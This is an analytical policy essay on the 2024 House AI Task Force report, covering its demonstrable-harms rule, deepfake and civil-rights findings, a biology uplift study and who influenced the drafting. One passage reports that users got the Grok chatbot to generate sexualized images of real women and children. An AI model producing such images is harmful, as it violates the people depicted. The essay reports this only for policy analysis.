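The rule appears in two chapters. The chapter on open models includes the recommendation to focus on demonstrable harms and physical threats. The chapter on content authenticity, or how people can tell whether an image, recording or text is genuine, includes a recommendation to "Address demonstrable harms, not speculative harms of synthetic content". Synthetic content is anything that AI has generated or altered.

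Some cases are easy to classify as actual or speculative harm. If a criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to wire money, there is a victim and a loss. The fear that faked videos will one day make voters distrust every recording is speculative. A faked video of a candidate released shortly before an election is harder to classify, because the video exists but nobody can show how many votes it changed.

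The task force's wording on open models allows for dangers that have not yet caused harm, since it lists physical threats alongside demonstrable harms. In the same chapter, the task force also advised judging CBRN threats by what a system can do. Under that approach, a test showing that a model could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent would give Congress a reason to act, even if nobody had made one. But for faked content, the task force wanted evidence of actual harm.

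The ACLU, a civil liberties organization, read the rule as applying to more than two recommendations. *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) includes its response among fifteen collected in the week the task force's report came out. Cody Venzke, a lawyer at the ACLU, understood the task force to want laws on generative AI, open models and free speech to be tailored to concrete harms, which the ACLU summarized as a call for narrow legislation.

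### How the task force treated each harm

| Harm | Place in the report | Main finding | Evidence | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Civil rights chapter | Misuse of AI can break the law and deprive people of their rights | A history of flawed decisions by businesses, agencies and police | Agencies must guard against it; explore transparency |
| Loss of privacy | Privacy chapter | AI can worsen privacy harms, and people have limited recourse | Abuse of personal data | Explore safer access to data; ensure privacy laws are technology-neutral |
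| Faked content, including intimate images | Content authenticity chapter | No single technical method can authenticate content | Fraud with cloned voices; fakes of real people | Address demonstrable harms; examine existing laws; ensure victims have the tools they need |
| CBRN attack | Passage in the open-models chapter | Too little evidence to restrict open models | No attack on record | Evaluate threats by capability |
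| Advanced cyberattack with open models | Passage in the open-models chapter | "Largely speculative" | Mixed | Keep monitoring |
| Loss of human control | Brief mention in the research chapter | "Theoretical safety concerns" | Two papers | None of its own |

The task force gave near-term harms three chapters and catastrophic risks a few passages, and it explained the near-term harms more fully. In the civil rights chapter, it traced bias to a system's design, its training data and mistakes by the people who use it. As the Legal Defense Fund (LDF, 2024), a civil rights law organization, noted in its response, the task force also accepted that a system can make existing bias worse even when its output is accurate. For example, software might correctly predict where police will make the most arrests. If police have always patrolled some neighborhoods more heavily, acting on the prediction sends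 still more officers to the same places.

The recommendations are weaker than this analysis would suggest. The civil rights chapter has five: keep people involved in highly consequential decisions, make sure agencies do not use AI to discriminate, give regulators the tools and expertise they need, explore transparency for people affected by AI decisions, and support technical standards. The only recommendation that uses the word "must" applies to government agencies. The task force asked Congress only to explore transparency, so a tenant rejected by screening software would get no right to learn that the landlord had used it.

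In its privacy chapter, the task force found that Americans have limited recourse for many privacy harms, but neither of the chapter's two recommendations would give them more. One is about sharing data in ways that protect privacy, and the other is about keeping privacy laws general enough to apply to any technology.

The task force's advice on faked content was closer to what victims needed. It wanted victims to have the necessary tools, but left Congress to decide what those would be. It also wanted Congress to work out how to divide responsibility among AI developers, the people who make the content and those who distribute it.

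The task force therefore gave near-term harms clearly more attention than catastrophic risks, but its proposals for action favored them much less. It neither discussed loss of control nor proposed action on it. CBRN threats are the exception, because the task force set an easier standard of proof for them than for faked content, but it didn't specify what Congress should do if a model failed the evaluation.

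### The case for the rule

The rule's supporters argue that regulation can also do harm, and that its victims are harder to see. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, praised the task force for putting demonstrable harms ahead of speculative risks and for rejecting what he called "AI doom" scenarios. He pointed out that AI could reduce existing harms, such as deadly errors in medical diagnosis. If Congress delayed a tool that catches such errors because of a danger that turned out to be imaginary, patients would die without being counted as victims of the law.

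Another argument rests on the principle of issue novelty. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, thought the task force had avoided overreach by concentrating on new risks that existing laws don't adequately cover. On this view, legislators who ask for a demonstrated harm must say who was hurt and why current law didn't help, and can then write a rule for that problem. Jordan Crenshaw welcomed the findings in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), writing that they closely matched the Chamber's own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach.

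Requiring proof of actual damage, such as fraud, also makes a law against faked content less likely to punish satire, which the First Amendment protects. Without that requirement, a law against misleading images can easily cover satire. In October 2024, for example, two months before the task force finished, a federal judge blocked most of a new California law against deceptive election content after the maker of a parody of Kamala Harris's campaign advertising sued.

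This concern explains why the ACLU, which wanted much stronger civil rights protections, agreed with the task force about speculative harms. But Venzke's agreement was conditional on the government looking for evidence. He welcomed the task force's call to learn more about when AI endangers privacy, elections, national security and safety, and linked it to NTIA's proposal that the government build the capacity to monitor and assess AI harms. Without that work, requiring evidence favors those who benefit when harms go unexamined.

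Obernolte, the chair, described the aim in looser terms than those of the rule in the text. He told NOTUS that Congress should balance the benefits of AI against "mitigating the potential harms", which includes harms that have not happened yet.

### When the first case would be a disaster

Waiting for proof works when the first cases of a harm are small. If a few people lose money to cloned voices, the police notice and Congress can act before many more people are defrauded. Waiting fails when the first case could kill thousands of people, because Congress would have no proof until the disaster happened.

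The lack of past disasters is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose that some kind of AI disaster has the same chance, p, of happening each year, and that ten years pass without one. The largest yearly chance that is still compatible with this record, by the usual 95 percent standard, comes from the equation

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05

which gives p of about 26 percent. A danger that large would still produce ten quiet years one time in twenty. With AI the problem is worse, because the models change every few months, and a safe record with old ones reveals little about the next.

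An alternative to the rule is to multiply the chance of a disaster by the damage it would do, and act if the result exceeds the cost of prevention. A one in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 trillion would justify spending up to $1 billion a year on a measure sure to prevent the loss. Supporters of the rule reasonably object that nobody knows the chance. A one in a million chance would justify only $1 million a year. Anyone who wants a restriction can pick a number that supports it, and the demand for demonstrable harm exists partly to prevent this.

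That answer does not require waiting for deaths, however. Engineers show that a bridge design is unsafe by testing it, and the task force's advice on CBRN threats follows the same logic. But the task force also found that current methods of testing AI lack rigor, so it was asking for evidence about the most serious dangers from tests it did not trust. In the research chapter, it proposed better tests without saying what Congress should do until they existed.

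The rule also requires the same evidence however burdensome a measure is. It makes sense to demand strong evidence before banning open models, since a ban would deprive many people of useful tools. Reporting test results to the government, as Toner and Fist had proposed, is much less burdensome, so weaker evidence should be enough. The task force could have required more evidence for more burdensome measures and still remained skeptical of speculative harms.

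Almost nobody made this objection when the report came out. None of the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected complains that the task force said too little about catastrophe. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, commended the report. Its director, Jason Green-Lowe, welcomed the proposals for more work on standards, evaluations and research, and highlighted a passage in which the task force accepted that some risks are "truly new". That choice made sense for a group that wanted legislation later, because under the principle of issue novelty a new risk is the best reason for a new law.

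Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children and technology, made the sharpest criticism of waiting. Amina Fazlullah, its head of technology advocacy, objected to the task force's "ex-post" approach of dealing with harms after they occur. She wanted basic transparency requirements and safety built into products from the start. She compared the alternative to Congress's inaction in the early years of social media, which she said left children unprotected. Her argument concerns serious but ordinary harms, so it requires no view about extinction. However, it relies on the comparison with social media, and researchers still disagree about how much the platforms harmed children and which features caused the harm.

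### A laboratory test of the biological threat

Researchers have since measured one of the dangers in a large experiment, without waiting for an attack. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. Over eight weeks in a laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic code.

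Only four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent) completed the core set of tasks. The difference was not statistically significant. These results support the task force's caution, and NTIA's point that information alone is not enough to make a weapon.

But the experiment could not rule out that AI made a difference. With only nine successes in total, it would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, for example, 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without it, though this difference also fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was from 0.74, which would mean that AI hindered people, to 2.62.

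This kind of experiment is much better evidence than an exam about viruses, because it measures what people can do with a model's help. It also avoids some of the faults that Burden, Narayanan and Kapoor found in ordinary tests. But it is slow. The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and companies had released better models by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The trial also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might gain more from AI than novices because they can carry out its suggestions.

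The trial weakens the case for restricting the models of 2025 on biological grounds, and it shows that demonstrable evidence of a risk can be gathered without waiting for a disaster. It can't settle the question for the far more capable models of December 2026. Under a rule that relies on evidence, somebody has to keep paying for such experiments and finish them faster.

### Documented discrimination and the mild response to it

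If proof of harm were enough to bring about action, the task force should have made its strongest recommendations on discrimination. Some victims were well known by December 2024. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driver's license photo to a shoplifter. Maya Wiley, president of The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, wrote in the organization's *House Bipartisan AI Task Force Report Recognizes Need for AI Safeguards* (2024) that faulty systems were denying people lifesaving health care and mortgages and sending innocent people to jail.

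Civil rights groups mostly welcomed the task force's account of the problem and asked for the measures it had left out. Wiley wanted regular testing and a ban on biased AI. Willmary Escoto of Access Now, a digital rights group, suggested requiring organizations to assess a system's likely effects before using it. Alex Ault of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law warned Congress not to "sign blank checks" for AI development while communities of color were harmed. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, was the harshest. She thought the task force had described many real harms but offered few meaningful policies to deal with them, and that it heavily favored adopting AI even where its benefits were unproven.

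The task force had a reasonable defense. Discrimination in hiring, housing and lending was already illegal, whether a person or a program did it, so the principle of issue novelty pointed to helping regulators enforce existing law. The task force also called its report a tool for identifying and evaluating proposals and "certainly not the final word", as the CRA pointed out. But its stated purpose, as Lawfare quotes it, was to detail the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed" to protect consumers and encourage investment, and asking Congress to explore transparency does not provide a standard.

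Courts have applied existing law to some AI systems. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed Derek Mobley to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants over 40. Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through companies that used Workday's screening software. He had not yet proved the claim, but the court could hear it without a law specific to AI.

The task force's recommendation to strengthen existing regulators also had a weakness, because it assumed that they would want to act. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it hurts one group much more than another, even if nobody intended it to. Most AI discrimination is of this kind, since a program has no intentions to prove. People can still sue under the relevant laws, as Mobley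 did, but they have to find out about the discrimination and pay for a lawyer.

Laura MacCleery of UnidosUS, a Latino civil rights organization, noted that people usually look for AI bias along familiar lines such as race and sex, but systems can also develop unexpected and arbitrary preferences. The resulting unfairness can go "undetected and uncorrected". A rejected job applicant sees only their own result, and without records of how the system treated everyone else, neither the applicant nor a regulator can demonstrate the harm. A rule based on demonstrable harm therefore works best for harms that victims can see, and it needs strong transparency requirements to work for the others. The task force recommended exploring such requirements.

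People also disagreed about which harms had already been demonstrated. Courtney Radsch of the Center for Journalism and Liberty, which campaigns against concentrated power in the news business, considered AI companies' unlicensed use of journalism theft, while the companies argued that it was lawful. Evidence of what the companies had copied could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what the law allowed. Radsch also criticized the task force for suggesting that Congress wait for the courts, and for leaving competition policy to an appendix on future topics.

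Alondra Nelson was the most clearly academic of the fifteen people Iyer and Hendrix quoted. She is a social scientist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and had led the White House science office under President Biden. Nelson was more positive than most of the civil rights groups. She praised the task force's attention to civil rights and intimate privacy and its evidence-based approach to open models, and saw its recommendations as a roadmap for a Congress that had mostly failed to act. Wiley's response mentions another academic, Sorelle Friedler, who was one of the seven professors who spoke to the task force. Friedler also sat on the advisory council of the Leadership Conference's technology center, and Wiley thought the report was better because the task force had heard from her and other council members. Wiley didn't say which passages Friedler had improved.

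### Intimate deepfakes after 2024

Faked intimate images are the clearest case in which Congress did what the rule implies. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Websites and apps that host users' content must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforces this duty, which took effect in May 2026.

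The bill had almost everything the task force looked for. The harm was clear, and the victims were willing to speak about it. One of them, Elliston Berry, was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nude pictures of her from ordinary photographs. The bill was narrow and put duties on the people who publish the images and the platforms that host them, not on developers of AI models. Kapoor and colleagues had recommended much the same focus on distribution. The House passed the bill by 409 votes to 2.

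The task force should not be credited with this law, because the Senate had already passed a version two weeks before the report came out. The timing also shows how slowly the rule can work. Users of an internet forum were making sexual deepfakes of actresses in 2017. Congress took more than seven years after these first well-documented victims to create a federal crime, even though almost no legislator disagreed on the subject.

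Proof of harm also does not guarantee a well-designed remedy. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that people could use the 48-hour rule to get lawful images removed, since platforms with so little time may delete images before checking them. The same worry about protected speech had led the task force to prefer narrow laws.

The law's limits became clearer around the end of 2025, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. The criminal provisions were already in force, but the platforms' duty to remove images would not take effect for several months. That duty begins only after someone has posted an image, and it does not require developers to prevent their chatbots from producing one, the kind of early precaution Fazlullah had asked for in 2024.

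In January 2026, soon after the Grok images spread, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible for sexual deepfakes and claim at least $150,000 in damages. Task force members Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Laurel Lee had sponsored the House version. The bill would give victims one of the tools the task force had mentioned but not named. The Senate had also passed the bill in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it then.

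## Who else could have produced the same recommendations

Before any professor spoke to the task force, most of its recommendations had supporters in Washington. The co-chairs had taken positions on AI regulation in 2023, and some of the staff had written AI bills. Federal agencies had published reports on the same questions, and companies were lobbying on them. Because so many people were asking for the same things, it also helps to look at what each group wanted and did not get.

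### The co-chairs

According to *Congressman Jay Obernolte on the Future of U.S. AI Regulation*, an interview by the Washington think tank CSIS, Obernolte is the only current member of Congress with an advanced degree in AI, which he earned at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 1997. The degree long predates modern language models and did not make him an expert on them, but it gave colleagues a reason to defer to him. Don Beyer, who was then studying for a master's degree in machine learning, said in a 2023 Press Herald article that Obernolte would have to be one of the first people he consulted on any draft law.

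Obernolte had also made up his mind about some of the main questions. In April 2023 he argued in Fox News' *AI expert in Congress warns against rush to regulation* that it made no sense to regulate AI until Congress knew precisely which dangers it wanted to avoid. Twenty months later, the task force told Congress to address demonstrable harms rather than speculative ones, for much the same reason. At the task force's first meeting, before any outside witness had spoken, he contrasted sector-by-sector regulation with European-style licensing. He was still promoting the sector-by-sector approach at a technology trade group's summit in April 2025, according to Nextgov's *Obernolte calls on fellow lawmakers to tackle sector-specific AI regulation* (2025).

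Lieu had started from nearly the opposite position. In *I'm a Congressman Who Codes. A.I. Freaks Me Out* (January 2023), he wrote that Congress could not realistically pass a separate law for each use of AI and should create a dedicated agency, which could act faster than Congress, employ experts, and reverse its own mistakes. His precedent was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines even though nobody fully understands how a molecule will affect millions of different people. Obernolte uses the FDA to argue the other side. In remarks that MeriTalk reported, he pointed out that it had already issued thousands of permits involving AI, which suggests that existing regulators can do the job.

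Lieu did not expect Congress to accept a new agency straight away, so he proposed a commission first. It would review the country's approach to AI regulation, advise on any new regulatory body that might be necessary, and develop a risk-based framework, according to a February 2024 summary (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2024). The task force did some of this work itself but didn't propose a new body, so Lieu got the gradual approach he had recommended without the agency it was supposed to lead to. He has since asked for more than the task force did. In November 2026 he was trying to pass a bill to create a "kill switch" for AI models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Artificial Intelligence*.

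The report does not reflect all of Obernolte's priorities either. Obernolte (2023) put data protection first in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI*, but the task force's privacy chapter contains only two mild recommendations. The report's general approach to regulation is still much closer to his views than to Lieu's.

Some of this may be due less to persuasion than to the requirement of unanimous approval, which favors whoever wants the least change. A single opponent could block a new agency, while relying on existing regulators required no one to accept anything new. Obernolte might have won this argument even if half the members had agreed with Lieu.

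### The staff who drafted the report

The task force credited its staff with drafting the report and thanked 22 of them by name. An invitation list in a travel filing with the Clerk of the House shows that twelve of them worked for the House Science Committee and four for the co-chairs. Connie Hsueh, one of the lead staff members, is not on the list but had a fellowship at the Science Committee. At least 13 of the 22 therefore came from that committee, although the task force's members sat on 20 committees. The Science Committee oversees the National Science Foundation and the federal institute that sets technical standards, so its staff knew the concerns of research universities well.

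Two people have a claim to be the report's main author. *Holten Stringer*, a biography published by Van Scoyoc Associates, the lobbying firm where he now works, credits him with directing the task force and calls him the report's "primary co-author". *Dean Alderucci*, a conference biography published by the AI Accelerator Institute, calls Alderucci the "lead author". Both biographies are partly promotional, and both claims could be true if the two men shared the work. Neither biography identifies the chapters either man wrote.

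Stringer has a bachelor's degree in economics and made his career in Congress and lobbying, while Alderucci is a researcher. TechCongress, a program that places technologists in congressional offices, says in *Dean Alderucci* that he has a dual doctorate in AI and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University and directs research at its center for AI and patent analysis. He has also published papers and taught AI courses. He was advising the Science Committee in 2024, so he hardly counts as a university researcher for that year, but he brought a researcher's training to the drafting.

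Appendix II lists only outside speakers, so it could not show this. A drafter with Alderucci's training could have found and understood Burden's criticism of AI tests without a professor's help, though there is no evidence that Alderucci wrote that passage.

Other staff members had come to Congress from science. Hsueh earned a doctorate in applied physics at Stanford, researching circuits that control single electrons, before she became a congressional science fellow, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Connie Hsueh, 2023-2024 AIP Congressional Science Fellow* (2023). Dahlia Sokolov came through the same institute's program in 2004 and stayed. She has a doctorate in bioengineering and worked on the National AI Initiative Act, which led to the NAIRR, according to *Dahlia Sokolov*, a biography from the publishers' association STM. Both women knew how to read a scientific paper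 and why researchers want federal grants, though neither trained in AI.

Universities also had a former representative on the staff. Cate Johnson, staff director of the committee's research subcommittee, had worked in federal relations for the University of Wisconsin–Madison, according to ITIF's *Catherine Johnson*. People in such jobs tell Congress what their university needs, so she would have known the case for federal research funding well, regardless of who spoke on the panels.

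Alan McQuinn, another lead staff member, came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology. ITIF's *Alan McQuinn* lists his publications there. In 2019 he argued for flexible financial regulation and for national digital rules that would override state ones. That year he also wrote a newspaper article with Daniel Castro, who later praised the task force for avoiding overreach. The task force did not recommend overriding state AI laws, so McQuinn's earlier opinions are a poor guide to its report, though these links could be read as signs of the think tank's influence. He had also been a fellow in the office of Anna Eshoo, who sponsored the CREATE AI Act.

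Committees depend heavily on staff scientists because Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had produced about 700 reports, in 1995. At a hearing some years before the task force existed, a member of the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee noted that many of the committee's staff had doctorates and helped other offices, but could not replace the agency. A few scientists who also draft bills cannot spend a year on one technical question. They have to rely on existing work, so well-timed agency reports and short policy memos have an advantage over long academic papers.

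Universities have continued to invest in this route. In 2026, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Sloan Foundation offered senior congressional staff a three-day AI seminar with the university's faculty, according to a filing with the House Committee on Ethics (2026). The invitation list includes Zach Atran, a Lieu adviser whom the task force had thanked.

### Federal agencies

Agency reports supply much of the task force's text, and agencies had regulated sector by sector for years. In November 2020 the White House budget office told agencies to avoid AI rules that needlessly hamper innovation, and to consider sector-specific guidance as an alternative to new regulation. In April 2023 four agencies that enforce civil rights and consumer law announced that their existing powers covered automated systems. Staff who read only government documents could have concluded from these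 that Congress should work through existing regulators.

Sector-by-sector regulation had support from agencies and congressional committees for reasons apart from its merits. Giving current regulators more tools and expertise suits any agency that hopes for a larger budget, while a new AI agency would take over some of its responsibilities. Congressional committees have a similar interest because they oversee the agencies and guard their own jurisdiction.

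The task force could also have benefited from academic work through the agencies, without consulting any professors. University researchers sat on the group that designed the NAIRR, and NTIA drew on work by Kapoor and colleagues.

### Companies, trade bodies and think tanks

Business groups had already published requests that closely resemble the report's principles. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce welcomed the report on publication day as close to its own position. That praise cannot show that the Chamber influenced the report, so its earlier requests are better evidence. In March 2023, 21 months before the report, an AI commission set up by the Chamber recommended risk-based regulation. It wanted policymakers to check whether existing laws already applied and to write new ones only to fill gaps, which is very similar to the task force's principle of issue novelty.

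Companies disagreed about how to regulate AI. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an agency to license the most capable models, while Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself. The task force's approach resembles IBM's request and contradicts Altman's. Anyone who claims that "industry" wrote the report would have to explain why it followed IBM's position and not OpenAI's, and the obvious explanation is Obernolte's own preference.

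The report differs most from industry's requests on state law. Many companies and sympathetic think tanks wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and Thierer's main complaint about the report was on this subject. If business groups had controlled the text, it would surely have included a firm recommendation on this.

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by supplying information and labor that busy offices lack. On this account, the Chamber and R Street could give Obernolte arguments, examples and allies for what he already wanted to do, without having to change his mind. The theory applies equally to professors, who can do the same for a member who already wants to fund research.

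### When expert advice changes a text

David Whiteman, a political scientist, studied how congressional committees used reports from the Office of Technology Assessment. In *The Fate of Policy Analysis in Congressional Decision Making* (1985), he distinguished three uses:

- **Substantive use.** People without a firm position rely on the analysis to form one.
- **Elaborative use.** People who have a position use the analysis to develop or refine it.
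- **Strategic use.** People who have settled their position cite the analysis to defend it.

Academic advice can change the main direction of a text only if it tells a committee something new before anyone important has decided. Once the members have committed themselves, an academic with something new to say can still improve the details, but is more likely to be cited in a footnote supporting their decision.

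Technical safe harbors are probably the best example of academic input shaping the substance of the task force's report. Few members are likely to have had an opinion on whether AI companies should suspend the accounts of people who test their models, so the researchers who proposed protecting those testers had no established view to overcome. Academic support for sector-by-sector regulation may have done little more than back a position Obernolte had taken before the experts came.

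Party also affects which research Congress uses. In *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (2025), Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang found that Democratic-controlled committees cited scientific research more often than Republican-controlled ones, and that the parties mostly cited different papers. The task force had equal numbers from each party, so any paper in its notes had passed a review that included both. But members probably read the footnotes less closely than the recommendations, and they could have left a paper in a note without agreeing with it.

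### Three passages compared

A passage is evidence of academic influence only if it would have been less likely to appear without academic work. The comparison is a ratio:

evidence ratio = (chance of the passage with academic input) / (chance of the passage without it)

A small, odd detail can be better evidence of academic influence than a major recommendation, as two examples with invented numbers illustrate. Suppose the task force had a 95 percent chance of supporting sector-by-sector regulation with academic input and a 90 percent chance without it. The ratio is about 1.06, so finding that recommendation in the report is almost no evidence of academic influence. Now suppose the phrase "technical safe harbors" had a 20 percent chance of appearing if staff had read the researchers' proposal and a 1 percent chance if they had not. The ratio is 20, so finding the phrase would be strong evidence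 that staff had read the proposal, even though it was unlikely to appear either way.

The ratings in this table are based on how closely each group's known position matches the passage and whether the group could have affected the drafting.

| Possible source | Sector-by-sector regulation | Shared research computing | Caution about restricting open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-chairs | Strong: Obernolte favored it from the first meeting | Strong: Obernolte supported the CREATE AI Act | Moderate: Obernolte wanted specific dangers identified before regulating |
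| Staff | Weak: no known campaign for it | Strong: Stringer had co-written the CREATE AI Act | Unclear: they drafted the text but had no known position |
| Federal agencies | Moderate: many already worked this way | Strong: the National Science Foundation was running a pilot | Strong: NTIA had just advised against restrictions |
| Companies, trade bodies and think tanks | Moderate: the Chamber and IBM wanted it, OpenAI wanted licensing | Moderate: companies backed the bill alongside universities | Moderate: Mozilla and others made the same case to NTIA |
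| University researchers | Weak: no distinctive academic argument | Moderate: they helped develop the idea years earlier | Moderate: they supplied the method, mainly through NTIA |
| **Best explanation** | Obernolte's existing view, strongly favored | The existing bill and pilot, strongly favored | NTIA's report, moderately favored |

Only Obernolte had both a clear early preference for sector-by-sector regulation and control over the process. Business support and agency practice made his position easier to defend, and the need for unanimous approval made the alternative harder to adopt. Academics may have supplied examples, but the passage would very likely have appeared without their input.

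The recommendation for shared research computing has many adequate explanations, which are hard to separate. Stringer's role is the most direct. Van Scoyoc Associates credits him with co-writing both the task force's report and the CREATE AI Act, so he didn't need professors to tell him that universities lacked computing power. The firm also credits him with helping to write an AI education bill for the National Science Foundation, and education is another area where universities got much of what they wanted.

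His work on the bill makes the weak recommendation on the NAIRR more puzzling. At a January 2026 hearing, Obernolte said the task force had "called for codifying" the resource, overstating the recommendation much as Beyer had, and described the CREATE AI Act as "my legislation" (*Opening Statement of Chairman Jay Obernolte*). Since the chair and a principal drafter both supported the bill, someone else's objection probably led to the mild wording. University researchers got less than they wanted on this subject despite having powerful allies.

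The passage on open models is the least certain of the three. NTIA's report best explains the reasoning because it was recent, official and on the same question, but it does not explain why the task force's conclusion was firmer. Obernolte's opinion that Congress should identify dangers before regulating them better explains the firmer conclusion, as does the enthusiasm for open models among companies and think tanks on the panel.

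The academic contribution is also easier to isolate here than in the other two passages. Many companies and agencies opposed restrictions independently of Kapoor and colleagues, but without the academics' work, NTIA would have had a less exact method and the task force would have had a less careful analysis to draw on.
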